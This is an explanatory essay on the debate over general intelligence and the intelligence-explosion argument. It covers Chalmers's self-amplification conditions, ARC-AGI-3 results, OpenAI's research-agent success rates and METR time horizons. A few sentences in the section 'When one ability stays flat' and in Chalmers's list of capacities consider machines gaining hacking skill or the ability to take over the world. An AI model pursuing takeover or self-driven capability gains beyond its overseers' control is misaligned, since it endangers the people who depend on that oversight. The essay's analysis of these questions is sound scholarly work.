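The dispute came up again in December 2025 between two of the best-known people in AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". His main example was chess, which he said humans play badly because our brains lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

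LeCun gave a fuller account in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with James Manyika of Google. If we had general intelligence, he said, a $30 gadget couldn't beat us at chess. He also cited the no-free-lunch theorems as proof that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. This holds across the set of all possible tasks, most of which are noise, but it doesn't show that a system can learn only a few of the tasks that have some pattern.

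Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any real, finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that brains and large AI models could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks both are approximately Turing machines of the kind that can run any program. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. Hassabis also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

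They disagree less than their tone suggests. LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, but he objects to the word "general". His chess example helps the singularity argument, because if people are bad at chess because they lack memory and speed, a machine with more of both could do much better.

### Unlimited time and a real budget

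Hassabis is right that a person can, in principle, carry out any computation. Suppose the $30 chess gadget performs ten million simple operations a second and thinks for ten seconds per move. A person with its program, a pencil and enough paper could work out the same moves. At one operation a second, without sleep, each move would take a little over three years. So by this method the person could match the gadget at chess given unlimited time, but not in an actual game.

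The philosopher Kenny Easwaran made a similar point in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. A universal machine can imitate any other machine, but usually runs much more slowly than the original. If intelligence includes responding quickly enough, the imitation may be much less intelligent. Easwaran added that the intelligence might belong to the program rather than to the machine that runs it, and in the chess example it clearly does.

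Universality is also too easy to achieve to count as general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 Noema essay by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, compares language models to ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, completed in 1945. With enough extra memory and time, ENIAC could have run any program that runs today, but nobody would say it had general intelligence.

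LeCun and three co-authors replied to Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They doubt that brains are even approximately universal, and argue that either way, people have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. They say we don't notice this because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

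A brain can certainly learn only a tiny sliver of all possible rules. A ten-by-ten grid of black and white squares can show about 10³⁰ different pictures, and a rule that sorts them into two groups has to place every one. Most such rules have no description much shorter than the complete list of placements, which no brain could store. But this argument again gives every rule equal weight. Nobody wants to learn a rule with no pattern, so being unable to learn one matters little. Chess is a better example of a blind spot because its rules are simple and people badly want to be good at it.

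The best evidence for Hassabis's side is what people have learned to do with limited resources. The human brain didn't evolve for algebra, violins or aircraft. Yudkowsky's example was that humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon. Human abilities extend well beyond the tasks that shaped the brain. This is a sensible meaning of "general", though it comes in degrees and is unrelated to being able to compute everything.

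### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to stop aiming for AGI and pursue "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. A system would have this if it could learn to do any human task better than people can, and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly the system learns new skills. They think a good target should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject the usual definitions of AGI for not meeting these criteria. In their view, Legg and Hutter's definition isn't feasible because it covers every computable environment, and definitions based on human abilities aren't consistent because those abilities aren't general.

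Their main argument is that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically nothing, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better at those few. They cite AlphaFold, which DeepMind built specifically to predict the shapes of proteins and which set a new standard for accuracy. They also cite "negative transfer", in which training a model on one task makes it worse at another. They conclude that tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should be done by separate AIs.

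The resource argument depends on the assumption that tasks have little in common. There are about eight billion problems that multiply one five-digit number by another. A child could never memorise all the answers, but can solve any of the problems by learning long multiplication. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together helps when they share a structure. How far specialists will outperform generalists is therefore an empirical question, which depends on how much structure the tasks we care about share.

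They also treat models that send each query to a specialised part of the network as a concession to specialisation. Such a model may be specialised internally, but its user still has one system that can do many things. Yudkowsky had told Chollet that it makes little practical difference whether a machine is one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues goals coherently.

The proposed replacement is more ambitious than most definitions of AGI. A system that can learn to beat people at anything they do is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, except that it is allowed time to learn. The proposal also leaves open which tasks count, because Goldfeder and colleagues include non-human tasks only if they have "utility" and leave others to define that term.

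### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the concept of general intelligence. He debated it with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), published on Aaronson's blog. Pinker didn't object to *g*, which he compared to horsepower, a meaningful variable that doesn't explain how a car moves. He thought most accounts of artificial general intelligence were either circular, such as "smarter than humans in every way", or mystical, such as a power to solve any problem.

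Pinker defined intelligence, much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do, as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball strategy is intelligent may depend on whether you want to win or lose, and on whether you are playing by professional or college rules. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that the future holds "just better and better gadgets" rather than a superintelligence.

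Andrew Gauthier, a reader of the blog, pointed out a weakness in this argument. The strategy changes with the rules, but the same player can devise both strategies, drive a car and translate a sentence. Pinker's examples show that an action is intelligent only relative to a goal, but not that every goal needs a separate intelligence.

Aaronson admitted he had no principled definition of general intelligence or superintelligence. Instead, he described a machine that almost anyone would call superintelligent, one that says whatever Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If the mind is a kind of computation, a sped-up simulation of Einstein's neurons would be such a machine. Aaronson then added thousands of sped-up copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker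 himself.

Pinker replied that Einstein was not exceptional in many areas. He was on the wrong side of arguments about quantum physics, and Pinker thought little of his proposal for a world government. Pinker also argued that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so a thousandfold increase in speed would hardly matter. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of candidates, a blind search that runs a thousand times faster gets only ten bits further in the same time, and experiments would still take as long as they do now.

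Aaronson replied to the point about search that the simulated Einstein doesn't search blindly, because it has all of Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before anyone speeds it up. The computer scientist Ernest Davis was not convinced. He suggested that if you sped up a mediocre physicist of 1910 a thousandfold, you would get thousands of mediocre papers. If speed doesn't turn a mediocre physicist into an Einstein, it's hard to be confident about what Einstein would have done with another thousand years.

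Aaronson's example shows, as he intended, that a machine could clearly be "superintelligent" without anyone agreeing on a definition, much as a man can be clearly tall without an official threshold. Aaronson later described his position as a qualified yes. But the example describes a small speed explosion. It gives us no way to tell whether a further machine is more intelligent than the fast Einstein, and Good's chain of ever better machines requires that comparison.

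He also pointed out that better gadgets might be enough to change everything. If each AI system had a narrow goal, but someone could train a system to outperform the best people at any given goal, people would be in much the same position as if a single superintelligence existed.

### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues take the opposite extreme from Pinker and argue that today's large language models are already generally intelligent. They use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Erika Johnson's description of their argument for the University of California, they look for breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth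 in each.

They argue largely by rejecting requirements that no person meets. Nobody knows everything or is good at every task, so general intelligence can't require perfection or universal mastery. It also doesn't have to work the way a human brain does or exceed human ability. They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. They judged that models had reached the first two.

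Chen and colleagues conclude only that if individual people have general intelligence, so do these models. In a comment on Daily Nous, Easwaran quoted the passage in which they set aside the view that nobody has general intelligence as too remote from most discussion of AI. LeCun could therefore accept their whole argument and still say that neither people nor models have general intelligence. Daniel Story, another commenter, found it odd that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by human tasks and then dismiss a demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans.

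The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that performance can't define intelligence. A gigantic table that listed a suitable reply to every possible message could produce a perfect conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin knows that nobody could build the table. With an alphabet of 30 characters, messages of 100 characters alone would need about 10¹⁴⁷ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He uses the example to argue that the right answers don't guarantee intelligence, because it also matters how a system arrives at them.

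This objection is fair against the definition but weak against the conclusion. Language models are far too small to be tables of this sort, and they often give good answers to questions that nobody has asked before. The table's most obvious limitation is that it can't deal with anything its makers didn't put in it.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence in terms of that ability, as a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience ...". Priors are what the system knows before it starts on a task. Generalization difficulty is how much the situations it must handle differ from those it has practised on. Goldfeder and colleagues quote this definition, and their own proposal resembles it.

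Chollet also wrote this as a formula. For each task, it divides the generalization difficulty by the sum of the priors and the experience, then multiplies by the skill the system reached and by how much the task matters. It then averages the results over all the tasks in the chosen scope. Suppose two systems become equally good at a task with a difficulty of 0.6. One started with 0.1 units of relevant knowledge and needed 0.2 units of experience, so its ratio is 0.6/0.3 = 2. The other started with 0.4 and needed 0.8, so its ratio is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. By this measure, the first system is four times as intelligent on this task.

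Under the formula, the flaw in Maudlin's table is that its makers supplied all its knowledge beforehand. A company also gets no credit for increasing a system's skill with ever more training data. But someone still has to choose the scope and the importance of each task, and Chollet calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense". Priors lower a system's score, but the no-free-lunch theorem implies that a system with no assumptions can't learn anything, so the aim is to learn a lot from modest assumptions.

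The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure this by using only tasks that depend on basic knowledge, such as the idea of an object. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post by ddxgz, reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

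The gap closed within months. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, lists Claude Opus 5 at 30% in July, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98% and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. The score depends heavily on how the model keeps track of the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning. Even the lower score was far above the spring scores.

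Efficiency is closer to what Chollet wanted to measure, and ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. ARC Prize compared Astra's moves with those of about 500 members of the public. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game from very little practice. But it covers only part of Chollet's formula, because the moves count as experience and nobody has measured the priors. Astra began each game with what it had learned from its training data, while the human players began with a lifetime of experience and the results of evolution, and nobody has a common unit for comparing the two. ARC Prize define AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and don't claim that Astra has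 it. Unlike most of life, the games are predictable and have fixed goals.

The same tests offer a rough comparison between specialists and generalists. ARC Prize also runs a competition for systems built specifically for these tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entries scored 91% on ARC-AGI-2 and 73% on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2, which OpenAI sells for general use, scored 96% and 100%. The comparison isn't fair, because the competition used different hidden puzzles and its entries can run offline, presumably on far less computing power. But it does show that a generalist with enough resources need not do worse than specialists on the tests they were built for.

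### Chollet's other arguments against an explosion

In his 2017 essay, Chollet cited the no-free-lunch theorem and also argued that every intelligence we know of is specialised. The AI systems of the day played Go or sorted images, and the minds of octopuses and humans are each specialised for the life of their own species. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, never develop normal human intelligence. Chollet concluded that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a civilisation, so a "brain in a jar" couldn't become ever more intelligent on its own.

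His observation about AI was accurate in 2017 but is out of date, since a single model can now write software, answer medical questions and learn a new game. Yudkowsky disputed the rest. He granted that the part of the brain that controls movement might never adapt to eight arms, but he expected that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, just as they learn to fly planes. As for children in the wild, he argued that human babies evolved with other people around, so there was no selection for brains that develop without them. It doesn't follow that an engineer couldn't design a mind that develops alone.

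Yudkowsky's best example was AlphaGo Zero. Humans built up their skill at Go over many generations, and no one who reinvented the game alone could beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and, after three days of playing against itself, was far better than any human. He saw no reason why general problem-solving should be fundamentally different.

Go differs from machine design because it has exact rules and a clear winner, so a computer can produce more experience just by playing more games. A machine that designs other machines has to test whether its designs work, which may take long and expensive experiments. Pinker made the same point about a sped-up Einstein. The need for experiments is a better reason to doubt an intelligence explosion than anything in the no-free-lunch theorem, though it doesn't rule one out.

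According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet also expected human intelligence to keep increasing as civilisation and AI advance, but only at a linear pace, like other scientific achievements. This forecast is compatible with all of Yudkowsky's replies. But intelligence can increase linearly only if it is a quantity that can be plotted against time, and Chollet had just argued that general intelligence doesn't exist.

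## The singularity argument without a single measure of intelligence

Someone who agrees with Chollet or Pinker that there is no such thing as general intelligence can still accept most of the singularity argument. Chalmers showed how in the section of his paper called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence". He replaced intelligence with two more specific capacities. Systems with more of the first, which he called *G*, can build systems with still more of it. (*G* is unrelated to the psychologists' *g*.) The second, *H*, is an ability we care about, such as skill at science, and it rises when *G* does.

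In the original argument, *G* and *H* are both intelligence. But *G* could be programming ability and *H* some kind of reasoning ability. If people can build a machine that programs better than they do, and that machine can build an even better programmer, and so on, then programming ability will explode. Reasoning ability will explode too if it rises with programming ability. This argument doesn't depend on how much either ability counts towards general intelligence.

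### Proportionality for one capacity

Chalmers also stated the conditions formally. Let *G*′ be a system's ability to create systems with *G*, measured by the highest *G* it could give to a successor. *G* amplifies itself if people can build a system with a higher *G* than their own and if, whenever a later system *a* has a higher *G* than another system *b*,

*G*′(*a*)/*G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*).

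This is the proportionality thesis from the original argument, applied to one capacity instead of intelligence. Suppose people have a *G* of 1 and can build a machine with a *G* of 1.2. That machine is at least 1.2 times as good a designer as they are, so it can build one with a *G* of at least 1.44, and the next can reach 1.728. At this rate, a hundredfold increase takes 26 generations.

The link between *G* and *H* can be much looser. For any level of *H*, there only has to be some level of *G* that guarantees it. In one of Chalmers's examples, *H* rises a hundredfold when *G* rises a thousandfold, which would take 38 generations at the same rate. But a link can satisfy this condition and still be too weak to matter. If *H* starts at 1 and gains one point each time *G* grows tenfold, *H* will eventually pass every level, but it will reach only 4 after 38 generations and will take 1,251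 to rise a hundredfold.

The choice of scale can also make an explosion look more impressive than it is. Suppose the design skill of successive machines is 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅞ and so on, never reaching 2. If we subtract each number from 2 and divide 1 by the result, we get 1, 2, 4, 8. This new measure ranks the machines in the same order, but it doubles every generation and so counts as self-amplifying. Chalmers mentioned that one might also require degrees of the measure to match degrees of the capacity, and his argument needs this requirement. It is easiest to meet when the measure has a natural unit, such as the hours a job takes.

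A capacity isn't necessarily self-amplifying. In his reply to critics, Chalmers recalled a teacher's point, made at a talk in Berkeley, that Good's argument seems to work just as well for teaching. A "superteacher" could teach people to be even better teachers, who would teach still better ones, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubted that a teacher who is 10% better can produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and he expected the limits of the human brain to bring diminishing returns. AI design may be different because a designer can replace the machine's "brain", whereas a teacher can't replace a pupil's.

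Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality was his comparison of Alan Turing with an average person. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that this comparison conflates intelligence with design ability. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design an intelligent system. So the example shows only that design ability matters.

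The restated argument seems to escape this objection, since *G* can be design ability. Thorstad answers that the example of Turing then fails for other reasons. It isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, and his achievement suggests that he was a far better designer than the average person, not just a slightly better one. Thorstad is right about Turing, and evidence for the thesis has to come from machines that do some designing themselves, which now exist. But if only design ability grows explosively, we still need a reason to expect other abilities to follow.

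### Which abilities would follow

Chalmers thought people care about the singularity because they care about particular capacities, such as doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about peace or being happy. Most of these don't amplify themselves, so they will explode only if they correlate with something that does. He called the strength of these correlations a substantive open question. Skill at calculation seems more likely than wisdom to rise with measured intelligence.

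However, Chalmers pointed out that the correlations need to hold only for some type of system that we could build, not for every possible mind. *G* can also raise *H* indirectly. For example, a better designer of AI may be no happier than a worse one but still be better at creating happy systems.

The indirect route makes the argument easier to defend, but it makes the outcome depend on what the designers want. If abilities are separate and developers have to train each one, as in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, then a machine that could design a wise system still has to decide to do so. Chalmers considered a lack of motivation the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

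The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen objected that intelligence depends on having a body and a world to act in. Chalmers replied that designers can put an AI in a robot body, surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate its environment along with its brain, although this takes more computing power. Heylighen had also suggested that a lack of values would slow an intelligence explosion, because values require a rich environment. Chalmers thought this would not be a problem for an AI that has such an environment.

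This is a good reply to the claim that machines can't have the kind of intelligence that needs a body, but it doesn't show that such intelligence would grow quickly. A program can run a thousand times faster on better hardware, but a robot learning to pour tea can't make the tea fall faster. It can practise faster in a simulation, if the simulation is accurate enough. Claude Fable 5.2's success with a simulated robot suggests that a model that wasn't built for robots can have at least some bodily skill. Heylighen's objection therefore works better as a doubt about whether different abilities would improve together. Programming ability could explode while abilities that need practice in the physical world improve slowly.

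### Optimisation power and efficiency

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the process with two other quantities. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving AI, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. As Thorstad sets out the relationship,

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

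If a company applies 100 units of effort a year and each unit of intelligence takes 50 units of effort, intelligence rises by 2 units a year. If the effort doubles to 200 but each further unit of intelligence takes 200, intelligence rises by only 1 unit a year.

This account has the advantage that the designers don't need general intelligence, since a team of engineers and many narrow programs can supply optimisation power together. But recalcitrance has no meaning without a unit of intelligence. One could measure a specific ability instead, such as skill at proving theorems, but each ability would then have its own recalcitrance. The quality of the design effort also has to be measured separately from its results. If a team's quality just means how much it raises intelligence, the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing.

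Recent models that track efficiency instead of intelligence need no such unit. In those that the philosopher Toby Ord discusses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, AI can already do research as well as people. If *A* is how efficiently it uses computing power and *C* is the total computing power available, the amount of AI labour is

*L* = *CA*.

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers, and they find a way to halve the computing power each one needs. The same chips can now run 20,000, who look for the next saving. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software improvements could plausibly make AI progress faster and faster, even if hardware stayed the same.

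The 20,000 researchers are no more capable than the first 10,000, so Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or, more precisely, a "labour explosion". He considers such models something of a lower bound on what might happen, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

A large enough labour explosion might be almost as dramatic as an intelligence explosion. Chalmers imagined a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thought such a being would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs, even if no better algorithms were possible. The Manhattan Project comparison overstates what speed can do, because a large part of the project was building plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking could not have finished those in a second.

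Extra copies also multiply only the abilities that the AI already has. Ord thinks it is unclear whether even unlimited effective compute would make current kinds of AI good at every intellectual task. Much of their recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and they may stop improving at tasks without such checks.

### OpenAI's research agents

AI companies have begun to measure how well their systems do AI research, which gives some evidence about both of Chalmers's conditions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

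The rates differ greatly between kinds of work. OpenAI gives three of the figures below. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds those for technical questions and for building environments, the settings where models practise or take tests.

| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
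| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Success rates vary less across broader categories of task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

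Skill at AI research therefore consists of several abilities, some much weaker than others. If a project required an agent to launch a training run, monitor it and write the code to serve the finished model, and success at each step were independent of the others, the agent would complete all three without help only about 7% of the time.

These differences don't refute the correlation that Chalmers needs, which depends on whether the abilities rise together. Monitoring a training run may just be easier than writing serving code. The success rates for shorter and longer tasks both at least doubled, as one would expect if the abilities were rising together. But OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they give the agents, so some of the increase may not reflect better agents.

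The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts of an approaching singularity rely too heavily on benchmarks with clear-cut answers. A well-known chart from the evaluation organisation METR tracks how long a task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time the task takes a human. Naam points out that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real research, and that the gap between forecasts and reality is growing. This is evidence against a tight link between ability on clear-cut tasks and ability in real research. A loose link could still hold, since OpenAI's agents are also getting better at real research, though more slowly.

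Agents seem to contribute least to deciding what to do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported in September that researchers rarely used agents for high-level planning. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports signs of change. The researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said an idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

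This is testimony from a few people about two models, but it bears directly on Thorstad's objection. Unlike Turing's computers, Codex has some ability to design AI. Proportionality also requires better designers to produce correspondingly better designers, which Codex's ability doesn't establish.

So far, the overall rate of progress shows little sign of such a loop. Infobae reported that each OpenAI researcher was running 11 times as much agent work in October as in May. But OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the best models since late 2024. The difference is small, and the periods don't match. Much of the growth in agent use is also too recent to have had its full effect on finished models.

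### When one ability stays flat

AI progress is already uneven. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that a version of Google's Gemini performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people. A self-amplifying capacity could make such gaps much wider.

Suppose skill at AI research grows by half in each generation. After 12 generations, machines do in an hour what takes today's researchers 130 hours. Their skill at mathematics and programming rises too, because a computer can check the answers. But the machines remain only as good as an experienced civil servant at predicting which school reforms will help pupils, because each reform takes ten years to show results.

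The self-amplifying part of the argument still holds in this case. Machines design better machines, and people soon have nothing useful to add. But these machines aren't ultraintelligent by Good's definition, since they don't surpass people at every intellectual activity. The first of them also wouldn't be the last invention people need to make, because people would still have to help design schools.

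Whether the machines count as Chalmers's AI++ depends on how we measure intelligence. If we set today's level at 1 for both abilities, the machines score 130 for AI research and 1 for predicting reforms. The ordinary average is 65.5, the geometric mean is about 11.4, and the minimum is 1. We don't need to choose between these figures to make the restated argument, but it doesn't show that the machines are generally far more intelligent than people.

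The argument does support predictions about particular abilities. If the ability to find flaws in software rises with programming ability, machines will become extraordinarily good at hacking, whatever happens to their judgement about schools. Each prediction is only as good as the evidence that the ability rises with skill at AI research. One dangerous ability could make the explosion matter enormously. But the prediction that machines will solve every human problem fails if a single important ability does not improve. A takeover of the world might also require political judgement that develops as slowly as judgement about schools.

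Chalmers's indirect route might still help. The machines could design a separate system that learns to judge reforms from the records of thousands of earlier ones. That would work if the ability had failed to improve only because nobody had built a good system for it. If the necessary evidence doesn't exist yet, even machines that work 130 times as fast would have to wait ten years for it. Heylighen's objection is strongest for abilities like judging reforms.

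An ability that doesn't improve weakens the singularity argument much more if AI research depends on it. Suppose choosing what to investigate takes up a fifth of the work, and machines never become better or faster at it than people. Even if the rest of the work took no time, research would go only five times as fast, not 130 times. Chalmers allowed for two capacities that amplify each other, but both would have to keep rising. Help Net Security noted that hard-to-automate tasks could hold back progress as they take up more of researchers' time. Codex's contribution to the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra therefore matters more to the singularity argument than the agents' 79% success rate at monitoring training runs.

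## Scales of measurement and growth without limit

Claims about an intelligence explosion usually concern the shape of a curve, which depends on what the vertical axis measures. Even if people agreed on how to rank every AI system by intelligence, they would still have to choose a number for each one. Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that few people recognise this problem, although the choice of numbers can turn exponential progress into linear progress.

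### Chess ratings and failure rates

Chess players compare their strength in Elo points. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Suppose a chess program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and gains 50 points a year. If we ignore draws, its progress looks like this:

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
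|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds, while the chance of winning hardly changes after year 16, even though all three columns describe the same games. An Elo lead is a logarithm of the odds, so neither measure is more correct. Ord notes that real chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo. Some papers contrast this with faster progress in other fields, but they could equally have called the chess progress exponential.

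Changing the scale of measurement can also turn a finite score into an infinite one. A machine that gets 90% of its tasks right fails once in every 10 tasks on average. At 99% it fails once in 100, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. The average number of tasks per failure, which engineers call the mean time between failures, is infinite for a machine that is right 100% of the time. Nothing extraordinary has to happen for a machine to reach that point, since a pocket calculator multiplying small numbers is practically there already.

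Ord compares this with a puzzle in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates he had used. Other coordinates remove it, though none remove the infinity at the centre. Similarly, an infinite time between failures becomes 100% if we measure the percentage of right answers instead. We could also rescale the Legg-Hutter score, or any other score with a ceiling, so that the ceiling becomes infinite.

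Taking a logarithm can't remove an infinity, because if a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too. Progress may look linear on one and exponential on the other, but if it reaches infinity on one, it does so on the other at the same time. Someone who predicts a mathematical singularity therefore doesn't have to choose between Elo points and odds, but does have to rule out measures like the percentage of right answers.

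### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, uses a natural unit, hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to how long the task takes humans, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

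A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do half of all tasks. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

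METR's original chart showed the longest horizon doubling about every four months. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, about seven times GPT-5's. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the chart in November with tasks that take people far longer. They found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

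The choice of tasks affects both the measured time horizons and how fast they appear to grow. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and recalculated the horizons of existing models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth from tenfold to seventeenfold a year.

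Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. For example, METR's more skilled testers may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

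A system's time horizon could in principle become infinite. According to Ord, the system would then do the kinds of task in the benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be uncreative, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

An infinite horizon, as METR defines it, would not even require reliable success. A model that succeeded at 60% of tasks of every length would have an infinite 50% horizon, because its success rate would never fall to 50%. The same model would have no 80% horizon, because it would not reach 80% success at any length.

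METR's tasks also cover a narrow range of work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The November update added work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results mean that we can't treat a time horizon as a measure of general intelligence, although they don't contradict the exponential trend on the other tasks.

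### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of an explosion start from the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kAʳ*.

*A* is some measure of an AI system's capability and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *r* determines how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 per year, the results are:

| *r* | Growth | *A* after 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years |
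|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 1.50 | 1.90 | 3.00 |
| ½ | quadratic | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4.00 |
| 1 | exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.39 |
| 2 | hyperbolic | 2.00 | 10.0 | infinite from year 10 |

The first three rows would be hard to tell apart in noisy data for the first five years. With *r* = 2, *A* equals 1/(1 − 0.1*t*), so it reaches 10 after nine years, 100 after 9.9 years and infinity after ten. Any *r* above 1 makes *A* infinite at a finite date, though with *r* = 1.001 that date is 10,000 years away.

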